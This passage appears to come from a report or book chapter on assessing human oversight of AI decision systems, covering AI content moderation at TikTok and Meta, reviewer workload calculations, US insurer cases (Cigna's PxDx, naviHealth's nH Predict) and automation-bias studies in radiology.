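There is no evidence that this happened at TikTok. Law gave MPs figures of 98.2 per cent in February 2025 and 99.3 per cent for the third quarter of that year. Better detection could easily explain the rise, but so could several worse things.

The spokesperson's sentence was accurate, but Law's version was easier to misunderstand. In the hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), he told MPs that "we removed 99.3% of violative content on a proactive basis", which sounds as though TikTok catches nearly everything. One MP had understood an earlier figure to mean that TikTok removed 90 per cent of misinformation before anyone saw it, and asked how many views the other 10 per cent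 got. Law pointed out that the figure covered all violations, then gave more statistics about videos that TikTok had taken down, and nobody asked about the videos it had left up.

These statistics are still useful as evidence of speed, which matters because a video does less harm if TikTok removes it within a day or before anyone watches it. TikTok claimed that the new arrangement would improve both speed and efficacy, but its published figures mainly measure speed.

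### More misinformation, or less?

At the same hearing, in March 2026, Law confirmed that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. He said the company tests such changes beforehand to see whether they lead to better outcomes, and that it had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. A comparison made before the cut is the right kind of evidence, and sharing it with a regulator is better than not sharing it at all. But Law did not describe the test or its results, or claim that Ofcom had endorsed the conclusion.

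He also told the committee that TikTok now passes 76 per cent less graphic violent or sexual content to human moderators. That benefits the moderators, who would otherwise have to watch it, but it is weak evidence of quality because the drop would be the same whether the AI judged those videos correctly or not.

Onwurah asked a better question, which was whether TikTok had more or less misinformation on it than a year earlier. Law did not have the answer with him. In a letter the following month, TikTok (2026) gave these figures:

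| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All removals | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Removals for misinformation | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Share of these before any report | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Share of these within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Share of these before any view | 80.1% | 93% |

TikTok clearly got faster. But when the letter answers a question about how much misinformation was on the platform, it gives only the amount TikTok removed. If TikTok found half of all misinformation in both years, the amount it missed rose from 1.3 million videos to 2.8 million. If it found half in 2024 and nearly all in 2025, users were much better off. The table is consistent with both possibilities. TikTok itself noted that removals can rise because of new tools or events such as elections and wars.

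One figure in the letter seems to answer the question directly, the fall in "violative" videos from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of all published videos. It is unclear what this percentage measures. If it is removals divided by published videos, then 175.3 million removals imply about 35 billion videos in the quarter, or some 380 million a day, yet Law had told MPs that users upload 100 million a day. The two figures must be counting different things. An assessor should ask what total each percentage is based on, and whether it includes violations that nobody found.

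The dates are also a problem because TikTok was still making the cuts during the last quarter of 2025. Even a perfect measure for that quarter could not show how well moderation works without the London staff. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection. That percentage describes how TikTok found the videos it removed, but not how many it missed or removed wrongly.

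Meta's witness at the February 2025 session, Chris Yiu, had described a more useful measure called prevalence, which is the share of the content users might see that breaks the rules. For terrorist content he put it at 0.05 per cent, or five posts in every 10,000. To estimate prevalence, a company has to check a random sample of what users see, so the estimate includes violations that the moderation system missed. Prevalence does not count wrongful removals, and the estimate is only as accurate as the people or software checking the sample. The sample also has to be large when violations are this rare.

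MPs did some checking of their own. In 2025 Emily Darlington took about ten minutes to find an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer that had no AI label and 2.8 million views. In 2026 Onwurah raised a police report that sexual abuse offenders had used TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children during livestreams. When asked how the new system had missed this, Law said that users upload 100 million videos a day. These examples show that serious violations get through, and they may point to a fault worth fixing. But they can't show that the cuts made things worse, since the Starmer video got through while the London moderators were still in their jobs.

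TikTok has continued to cut staff. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the workforce there would shrink by about 300 overall, even after the company created 320 new posts. TikTok announced another round of Dublin cuts weeks later. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes both companies as dismantling moderation teams in Europe while relying on AI and moving some of the work elsewhere.

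### Meta's test result

Meta cut jobs after it began using AI to review its own new products. Its moderation of users' posts is a separate operation and has had its own job cuts.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was "transforming our approach" to moderation with more advanced AI systems. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June and that Meta wanted to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year. The headline is misleading because the 90 per cent refers to review tasks, not staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target is for specific content formats. People still have to review the remaining tenth, which is probably the hardest part and could take far more than a tenth of the staff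 time.

Headcount is hard to establish because many moderators never worked for Meta itself. A contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A minority union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies. The layoffs came before the March 2026 change, so they don't count as a result of it, but a comparison that starts in March 2026 would leave those moderators out of the baseline.

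In November 2026 several unnamed Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. One said that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", and the Guardian reported that Meta had cut some teams by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), the same employee had several times gone to raise a problem with a team and found that the whole team was gone. Staff said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often takes down posts that it should leave up.

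Meta replied with test results, claiming that on average its new systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 per cent more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). It added that users can appeal.

The test result is much better evidence than TikTok's proactive share because it compares AI with people and seems to cover both kinds of mistake. It also deserves more weight than a few anonymous complaints about error rates, since employees see only some of the mistakes and may fear for their jobs. Employees are more reliable on whether a team still exists, so their accounts and the test result could both be true.

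*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a count by an outside monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. The increase could reflect more wrongful removals, more reporting by users, or more accounts that broke the rules. The count is a good reason to ask Meta for its own figures, but it can't replace them.

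### What would make the test convincing

Meta has not said what it counted as a mistake, or how often its human moderators made one. If they got 10 per cent of removals wrong, a 13 per cent improvement would bring that down to 8.7 per cent. If they got 1 per cent wrong, it would prevent about one mistake in every 800 removals.

The number of wrongful removals depends on how many posts are reviewed as well as on the error rate. Suppose people remove 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Reviewing the same posts, the AI finds 10 per cent more real violations, 99,000 instead of 90,000, and 8.7 per cent of its removals are wrong. That makes about 9,400 wrongful removals, so the AI finds more violations and makes fewer mistaken removals. But AI is cheap enough to review far more posts than people could. If it reviews three times as many similar posts, it will wrongly remove about 28,000, along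 with many more that did break the rules. One of the Guardian's sources made this point about scale, and it is compatible with everything in Meta's statement.

The result could depend on which posts Meta used. When a company routes posts by difficulty, the AI keeps the easy ones and people get the difficult ones. If Meta compared the AI's record on easy posts with people's record on difficult ones, the AI could look better even if it was worse at both. In a fair test, the AI and people would judge the same random sample, and experts who did not know which decisions came from the AI would decide the right answers. Meta may have done this. It should also say who the "humans" were, because it is easier to beat a rushed contractor than a specialist who has enough time.

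Some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them serious, such as leaving up a death threat. If the AI makes 870 mistakes, 100 of them serious, it makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but twice as many serious ones.

Appeals can reverse wrongful removals, so a company might reasonably tolerate more of them if the appeals work. An employee told the Guardian that it had become "so much more difficult" to reach someone at Meta who could help, especially with a subtle case. If that is typical, Meta's assurance that users can appeal is worth less than it was. Appeals also do little to catch missed violations, because a person who posts a threat has no reason to appeal when it stays up.

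Meta's average is most likely to differ from the staff accounts in languages other than English, where Meta's record was poor long before the recent cuts. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, quotes a consultancy hired by Meta as saying that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala during anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018. In 2024 Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements, written in English and four Indian languages, that abused Muslims and called for their elimination. APC treats this history as a warning against cutting staff further. It could also support the opposite view, since a language model that reviews Sinhala posts around the clock might do much better than two people. Deciding between these views requires separate figures for each language.

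### How an average can hide a loss

Separate figures for each language matter because the overall error rate can fall while moderation in some languages gets worse. Suppose 90 per cent of the posts a platform checks are in English. After it replaces most of its moderators with AI, the error rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent in English but rises from 8 to 11 per cent in other languages. The overall error rate still falls, from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent.

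| | Posts | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 3,600 (4%) |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| All | 100,000 | 5,300 (5.3%) | 4,700 (4.7%) |

The company can truthfully say that its AI makes about 11 per cent fewer mistakes overall than people did, even though mistakes on posts in other languages have risen by 38 per cent.

The overall error rate could fall even if the rate in other languages rose much further. With the English error rate at 4 per cent, the overall rate stays below its old level until the rate in other languages reaches 17 per cent, more than double what it was. The smaller the share of posts in other languages, the higher their error rate can go without raising the overall rate. If only 1 per cent of posts were in other languages, the AI could get every one of them wrong and the overall rate would still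 be below 5 per cent, compared with just over 5 per cent before.

With separate figures for English and other languages, the company can also see where to keep its moderators. If AI reviews the English posts and people review the rest, they make 3,600 errors in English and 800 in other languages. The total of 4,400 is lower than either people or AI would make alone. The company would need moderators for only a tenth of the posts, but they would have to know the other languages. A company that looks only at the average might well lay those moderators off first, because their teams are small and handle few posts.

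Language is only one way to divide the posts. The same thing can happen with political speech, posts by teenagers, or slang that one community uses harmlessly and another as an insult. At the insurer with the burst-pipe claim, the AI might get better at reviewing claims about car accidents and worse at those about water damage, and the average would improve if most claims were about cars.

### Figures to request

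An assessor should ask for errors broken down by severity and by group, such as language, with missed violations and wrongful removals counted separately. The company should choose the groups before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report the flattering ones. It should also sample extra posts from small groups. A random sample of 10,000 posts will contain about ten in a language that makes up 0.1 per cent of the total, which is far too few to estimate an error rate.

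To count missed violations, the company has to randomly sample the posts it left up. TikTok's letters do not include this count. If a company will provide only one figure, this is the one to insist on, because users cannot appeal against a violation that none of them noticed. People who know the language and the rules should check the sample, because the same AI system would probably miss the same violations again.

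If a company reverses 2 per cent of the decisions that users appeal, its decisions may be excellent, or the same AI may be reviewing the appeals and upholding its original decisions. The assessor should therefore ask how many users appealed, what share of appeals a person decided, and how often that person reversed the AI. The number of appeals may fall simply because the company has made the appeal button harder to find.

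The last figure is the time it takes to correct a mistake, for both kinds of error. The assessor should ask for the slowest tenth of corrections in each language as well as the median, because a company can correct most mistakes within an hour and leave the difficult ones for weeks. If Meta has cut some teams by two-thirds and disbanded others, the damage may appear first in the slowest tenth, in cases that the AI cannot settle and too few people are left to handle.

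## Checking that reviewers have the time and the authority to disagree

A reviewer can disagree with an AI system only if she has time to read the file and the power to change the result. Time is easier to check, because it only requires dividing the hours spent reviewing by the number of files, and the organisation usually has both figures.

### The capacity calculation

The assessor works out

minutes per case = (reviewers × productive minutes per day) ÷ cases per day that need a person

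and compares the answer with the minutes a competent review takes. Productive minutes are what remains of the working day after breaks, meetings and training.

A hypothetical claims office had forty reviewers, each with six productive hours a day. They handled 1,200 files a day, which gave them 12 minutes a file, the time a competent review took. The office then gave the first-pass review to an AI system and kept eight reviewers, who together had 2,880 minutes a day.

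| Arrangement | Files for a person | Minutes each file needs | Total minutes needed | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty reviewers, before the cut | 1,200 | 12 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Eight sign off every file | 1,200 | 12 | 14,400 | 2,880 |
| Eight review flagged files | 180 | 12 | 2,160 | 2,880 |
| Eight review flagged files that are harder | 180 | 20 | 3,600 | 2,880 |

If the eight reviewers sign off every file, they have 2.4 minutes for each. AI can make checking faster, for instance by showing the relevant policy clause beside the invoice, but it would have to make a competent review five times as fast to fit that time. If the office claims it does, it should be able to produce timings that show this.

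Routing only some files to reviewers helps a lot. If the AI flags 180 files a day for a person and settles the other 1,020 alone, reviewing the flagged files at 12 minutes each takes 2,160 minutes. The reviewers then have 720 minutes left, enough to audit 60 of the files the AI settled.

But if each flagged file takes 20 minutes, the team is 720 minutes short before it audits anything. The office would need ten reviewers for the flagged files alone, and twelve to keep the audit as well.

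This shortage may never show up as a backlog, so an empty queue is poor evidence that reviewers have enough time. If the reviewers took the full 20 minutes, they would finish 144 files a day, and after twenty working days 720 files would be waiting, which any manager would notice. If they cut each review to 16 minutes, they would clear the queue every evening.

### Why the flagged files take longer

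The office's old average of 12 minutes came from a mix of easy and hard files. If 180 of the 1,200 files had always taken 20 minutes each, the other 1,020 would have averaged about 10.6 minutes. Once the AI takes over those 1,020, the reviewers' average rises to 20 minutes, even though the remaining files take no longer than before.

This tends to happen when the routing rule sends people the files the AI is uncertain about, because missing documents and contradictory dates make a file hard for people too. Bainbridge described the same pattern in control rooms. However, a rule that sends people every claim above £20,000 will pick out many simple ones, so the assessor should time the flagged files before assuming that this is happening.

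Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) counts the response to a judgement, such as drafting a reasoned rejection, as a separate part of the reviewer's load. Suppose the claims office's reviewers overturn 10 per cent of the 180 flagged files and need an extra 15 minutes to write up each reversal. The extra write-ups would take 270 minutes a day, more than a third of the time meant for the audit.

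The best way to find out how long a proper review takes is to give experienced reviewers a random sample of flagged files, with no target to meet, and time them from opening each file to sending the letter. The office's own log is a weaker source because it records how long each file was open, and if reviewers have been rushing for months, the rushed times will look normal.

Some evidence suggests that less time makes review worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more and weaker patents. Granting was presumably the easier choice for a hurried examiner, and in the claims office the easier choice is to accept the AI's recommendation.

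The number of flagged files can vary widely with how the AI is set up, even when accuracy barely changes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to sort 1,200 questions from British MPs into policy topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups with nearly the same accuracy and, in each, flagged any output with a score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41 per cent. At those rates, the claims office would have between 11 and 492 flagged files a day. Reviewing 492 files at 12 minutes each would take twice the time the eight reviewers have.

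The 0.9 per cent may be partly an artefact, because the model in that set-up reasoned before it answered and Yorke's procedure may have read the score too early. But a claims office could make the same mistake and take it for a success, since the reviewers' workload would almost disappear. The flags were nearly useless, as unflagged outputs were 68.7 per cent accurate, compared with 68.5 per cent for the whole batch. An assessor should ask who chose the threshold, and whether they chose it to suit the files or a team of eight.

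### Capping the number of cases

Naito states the capacity condition as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The paper then asks what happens as the load grows. If capacity stays constant,

years until overload = ln(C ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth in load).

Reviewers at the claims office have 2,880 minutes a day, and the flagged files, at 12 minutes each, take 2,160 of them. If the number of flagged files grows by 10 per cent a year, they will fill the reviewers' day after three years. At 30 per cent, they will fill it after about thirteen months. The time left for the audit shrinks well before that. After one year of 10 per cent growth, reviewers will have 198 flagged files a day and time to audit only 42 others.

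If the review load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that enters review. An institution would score each submission on features that software can count, and anything beyond the cap would have to meet further conditions, such as a wait. In Naito's simulation, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, but Naito assumed the parameter ranges rather than estimating them from data.

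Naito wrote for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. An insurer is in a better position, because the number of its customers limits the number of claims. Content moderation is much closer to Naito's case. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) mention a similar danger that, when several AI agents work together, oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

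A cap is still useful to an insurer even if it is only a written number. The claims office's eight reviewers can handle at most 240 flagged files a day at 12 minutes each, or 144 at 20 minutes, assuming no audit in either case. The office should decide in advance what happens to files above the cap. If they wait, a customer lives with a ruined ceiling for longer, so a decent plan includes extra reviewers the office can call on after a storm. The worst plan is to let the AI settle the overflow, because the busiest days would then get the least oversight.

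### Reviewing at 1.2 seconds a claim

Two cases from US health insurance show that review can become very cursory for reasons other than layoffs. One insurer designed a process that let it avoid hiring more doctors, and the other employed more clinical staff after the change than before.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna had used for over a decade. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, called medical directors. Former employees said the doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former employee said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

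According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even the 2.4 minutes in the overloaded claims office is 120 times Cigna's average.

One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test itself had found one. An independent reviewer later judged the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This is a single case, chosen by journalists, so it is weak evidence of how often PxDx was wrong. Appeals wouldn't reveal the error rate either, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

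Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software approves and pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A physician whose claim is denied can, it says, correct the code and resubmit. Cigna also says that the process uses no AI or algorithms, and its court filing denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025).

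Most of this doesn't bear on whether the doctors reviewed anything. The 94 per cent figure covers claims the software paid, while the 1.2 seconds applies to those it didn't. A simple list of codes can be wrong about a patient, as a language model can. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor has little to judge when a code is missing from a list. If so, the company could have let the software return the claim and ask for a different code. Instead, it sent letters signed by doctors saying that the care was not medically necessary, and many US states require a doctor to review that kind of finding.

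Patients sued Cigna over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let their claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead in part, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August left two named plaintiffs. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), twelve days later, the two sides asked for more time. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

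### Speed targets

Cigna's doctors also handled cases in which they were supposed to look at the file, such as requests to approve a drug or an operation in advance. Nurses rather than AI made the initial check, but like the reviewers who remain after staff cuts, the doctors received a recommendation and could accept or change it.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Cigna measured its reviewers. A monthly dashboard set a "handle time" for each type of case, which was four minutes for most advance approvals. Debby Day, a medical director who had worked there for nearly fifteen years, took longer. She found a newborn's file that listed the mother as the patient, and a scan that had been denied as a neck scan but was actually of an injured hip. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a productivity level of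 at least 70 per cent and threatened her with dismissal if she missed it.

Cigna wouldn't explain the score, but the reporters found a formula that reproduced it exactly for 87 per cent of the doctors:

score = (cases completed × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked.

In the claims office, a reviewer who is allotted 12 minutes per file and completes 30 files in her 360 minutes scores 100 per cent. If she gets only the harder files and gives each the 20 minutes it needs, she completes 18 and scores 60 per cent, which is below Cigna's threshold of 70 per cent. To reach the threshold, she would have to complete 21 files, at about 17 minutes each. If nobody updates the target after the AI takes the easy files, every careful reviewer can be rated a poor performer.

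Cigna disputes this account. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said that the handle times were averages, that it used the dashboard mainly to work out how many doctors it needed, and that its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Planning staffing is a good reason to track handle times, because it requires knowing how long cases take. But Cigna also said that managers might use the metric to discuss a doctor who was far out of line with colleagues. In a 2019 email, Day's manager had told her that the volume of cases was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says that pay did not depend on handle times or denials.

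Day's most useful complaint is that the dashboard left out how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. She asked, and nobody would tell her. An assessor should ask the same question of any organisation that ranks reviewers by speed.

### Targets tied to the algorithm's answer

A speed target discourages reviewers from disagreeing with the machine, because disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. A target can also penalise disagreement directly, by measuring how far reviewers depart from the machine's output.

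Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described such a target at naviHealth, which manages care for older patients who leave hospital for a nursing home. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million others in a database to estimate how long the stay will last. Care coordinators or case managers follow the patient's progress, and doctors decide whether to end payment.

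Internal documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' total stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1 per cent. If the predictions for ten patients added up to 100 days, their actual stays had to total less than 101. A patient who caught pneumonia and needed five extra days would put the case manager over the target unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

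Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who lost her job there, said that when case managers dared to request longer stays, most of their requests failed. One case manager, who had 27 patients and in one recent week had 40, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. The doctors above them may not have corrected for this, since a supervisor told staff that one doctor was not necessarily reading everything they wrote.

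UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators have the authority to approve care but not to deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case.

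This is a good design on paper, because a denial needs a doctor and an approval doesn't. But much of what STAT reported could still happen under it. The target applied to coordinators, who decide whether to extend a stay or refer the patient to a doctor who might end it. Pressure on coordinators would change which cases the doctors see and the recommendations in the files, even if no doctor ever looked at the prediction. Whether the doctors could correct for this depends partly on how many referrals each one gets in a day, which the memorandum doesn't give.

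In *Lokken*, the class action against UnitedHealth, the judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth began using the nH Predict tool in July 2019, so these documents could show whether incentives changed at that time. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the source code. An assessor of any similar system should ask for much the same documents.

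The order cites the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is troubling, but the insurer introduced a contractor, new procedures and an algorithm at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them. Some earlier approvals may also have been wasteful.

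The case is moving slowly. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Testing whether a reviewer can disagree

An assessor can test a reviewer's authority by sitting beside them and following one disagreement with the AI to the end. The assessor counts the steps it takes to accept the AI's recommendation and the steps it takes to reverse it, and checks that the reversal reached the customer. Job titles and policies are weak evidence of authority, because almost every organisation's policy allows reviewers to disagree.

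An acceptance often takes one click, while a reversal needs a form, a written reason and perhaps a supervisor's approval. If that takes ten extra minutes in the office where reviewers have 2.4 minutes a file, each reversal uses up the time for four other files. Written reasons discourage careless reversals and help engineers find faults. The organisation can keep them and still remove the imbalance by allowing extra time for reversals or by requiring a short reason for a random share of acceptances.

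Next the assessor should find the reviewers who disagreed most often in the past year and see what happened to them. Their appraisals, bonuses and any orders to retrain are more informative than a policy against retaliation. Former naviHealth employees said managers questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date needed retraining. A high rate of disagreement can be a sign of poor judgement, so a manager may be right to look into it. The assessor should find out whether the manager checks if the reviewer was correct, because retraining people for departing from the AI without that check teaches them to agree with it.

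A claims reviewer may be free to refuse a payment the AI approved but need permission to pay a claim it refused. The overall override rate would not show this, so it helps to look at each direction of disagreement separately.

The assessor should also check that someone can stop the system. Suppose a reviewer in the claims office notices that the AI has misread the dates on three water-damage claims. She can correct those three, but somebody also has to stop the AI from settling the other water claims that day. The assessor should ask who that is, whether they were on duty last weekend, and how long it took to stop the system last time. If nobody has ever stopped it, the office can run a drill. Whoever stops the system needs spare capacity and protection from reprisal.

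If the office takes 100 water claims a day away from the AI, human reviewers will need 1,200 minutes to handle them. That leaves 1,680 minutes for flagged files that need 2,160. A manager who knows this will hesitate to halt the AI's work on these claims, even if the policy clearly permits it. The power to halt is therefore of little use unless the office has spare reviewers or is willing to let customers wait.

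### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. As Naito summarises it, a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing responsibility without keeping meaningful control. Blaming the reviewer protects the system and those who designed it. The captain of the USS John McCain may have been in a similar position.

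The PxDx doctors only partly fit the description. Their names were on the denial letters, and ProPublica's article named several of them, although other people had written the list and designed the process. But they were senior physicians who could have opened a file or objected. Lynch had less control. Families screamed at her about decisions a doctor had made, and she told them she was just a messenger.

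An assessor can check whether the job description holds the reviewer responsible for things she can't control, by listing each thing she answers for next to the power she has over it. In the claims office, there are 1,200 decisions a day, or 150 for each of the eight reviewers. At 12 minutes a file, each reviews 22 or 23 flagged files a day and audits seven or eight others. If her job description makes her "accountable for the accuracy of all decisions", she answers for about 120 a day that she never saw. It would be fairer to make her responsible for the 30 she reviews, and a named manager responsible for the routing threshold, the error rate among unreviewed decisions and the number of reviewers.

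The assessor takes the incident records for the last twenty or so wrong decisions that reached a customer and notes the cause each one gives and what the organisation changed afterwards. If nearly all of them give reviewer error as the cause and retraining as the remedy, and none mentions the threshold or the caseload, the organisation is probably blaming its reviewers for failures in the system around them. Some reviewers really are careless, and one who had the whole file, twenty minutes and the power to reverse the AI can fairly be blamed for missing an obvious error. The record has to include how many files the reviewer had that day and what her screen showed her, so that the assessor can tell whether she was careless or had no reasonable chance of catching the error.

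## Testing whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

A reviewer can have the whole file, twenty minutes and the power to reverse the AI, and still accept a wrong answer. To know how often this happens, an assessor has to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch. This is necessary even when the reviewers are plainly good at their jobs, because many of the people who missed errors in experiments on checking were good at theirs too.

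### Automation bias in skilled people

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast X-rays. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

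| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. It also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The table also combines two effects, since good suggestions may have helped the readers while bad ones misled them.

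*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoided both problems. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less.

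False alarms did not make the readers less accurate. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy mammogram, the readers cleared it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent unaided. Perhaps a mark gives readers something specific to examine and reject, whereas nothing draws their attention to a cancer the AI missed. If claims work is similar, reviewers are more likely to catch the AI's error when it names an invoice it has misread than when it never mentions the invoice.

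Some experts do resist wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of these wrongly marked scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both with and without AI. Each figure comes from 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it is a good reason for an organisation to test its own reviewers rather than rely on discouraging results from radiology.

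### Complacency when the AI is usually right

People tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable, a tendency researchers call complacency. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the twelve regular AI users interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in a situation close to that of reviewers who sign off AI output. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages before "sending" them. Four replies contained significant errors. One mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug, and only five physicians caught it. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and one physician caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors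 in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, yet 90 per cent of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy.

The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become complacent because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it. To test it, they would have had to give other physicians the same four errors among drafts that were more often wrong. The physicians might also have missed some of these problems when writing their own replies.

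### Rare errors

The evidence is better for a related problem, which is that people miss things more often when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

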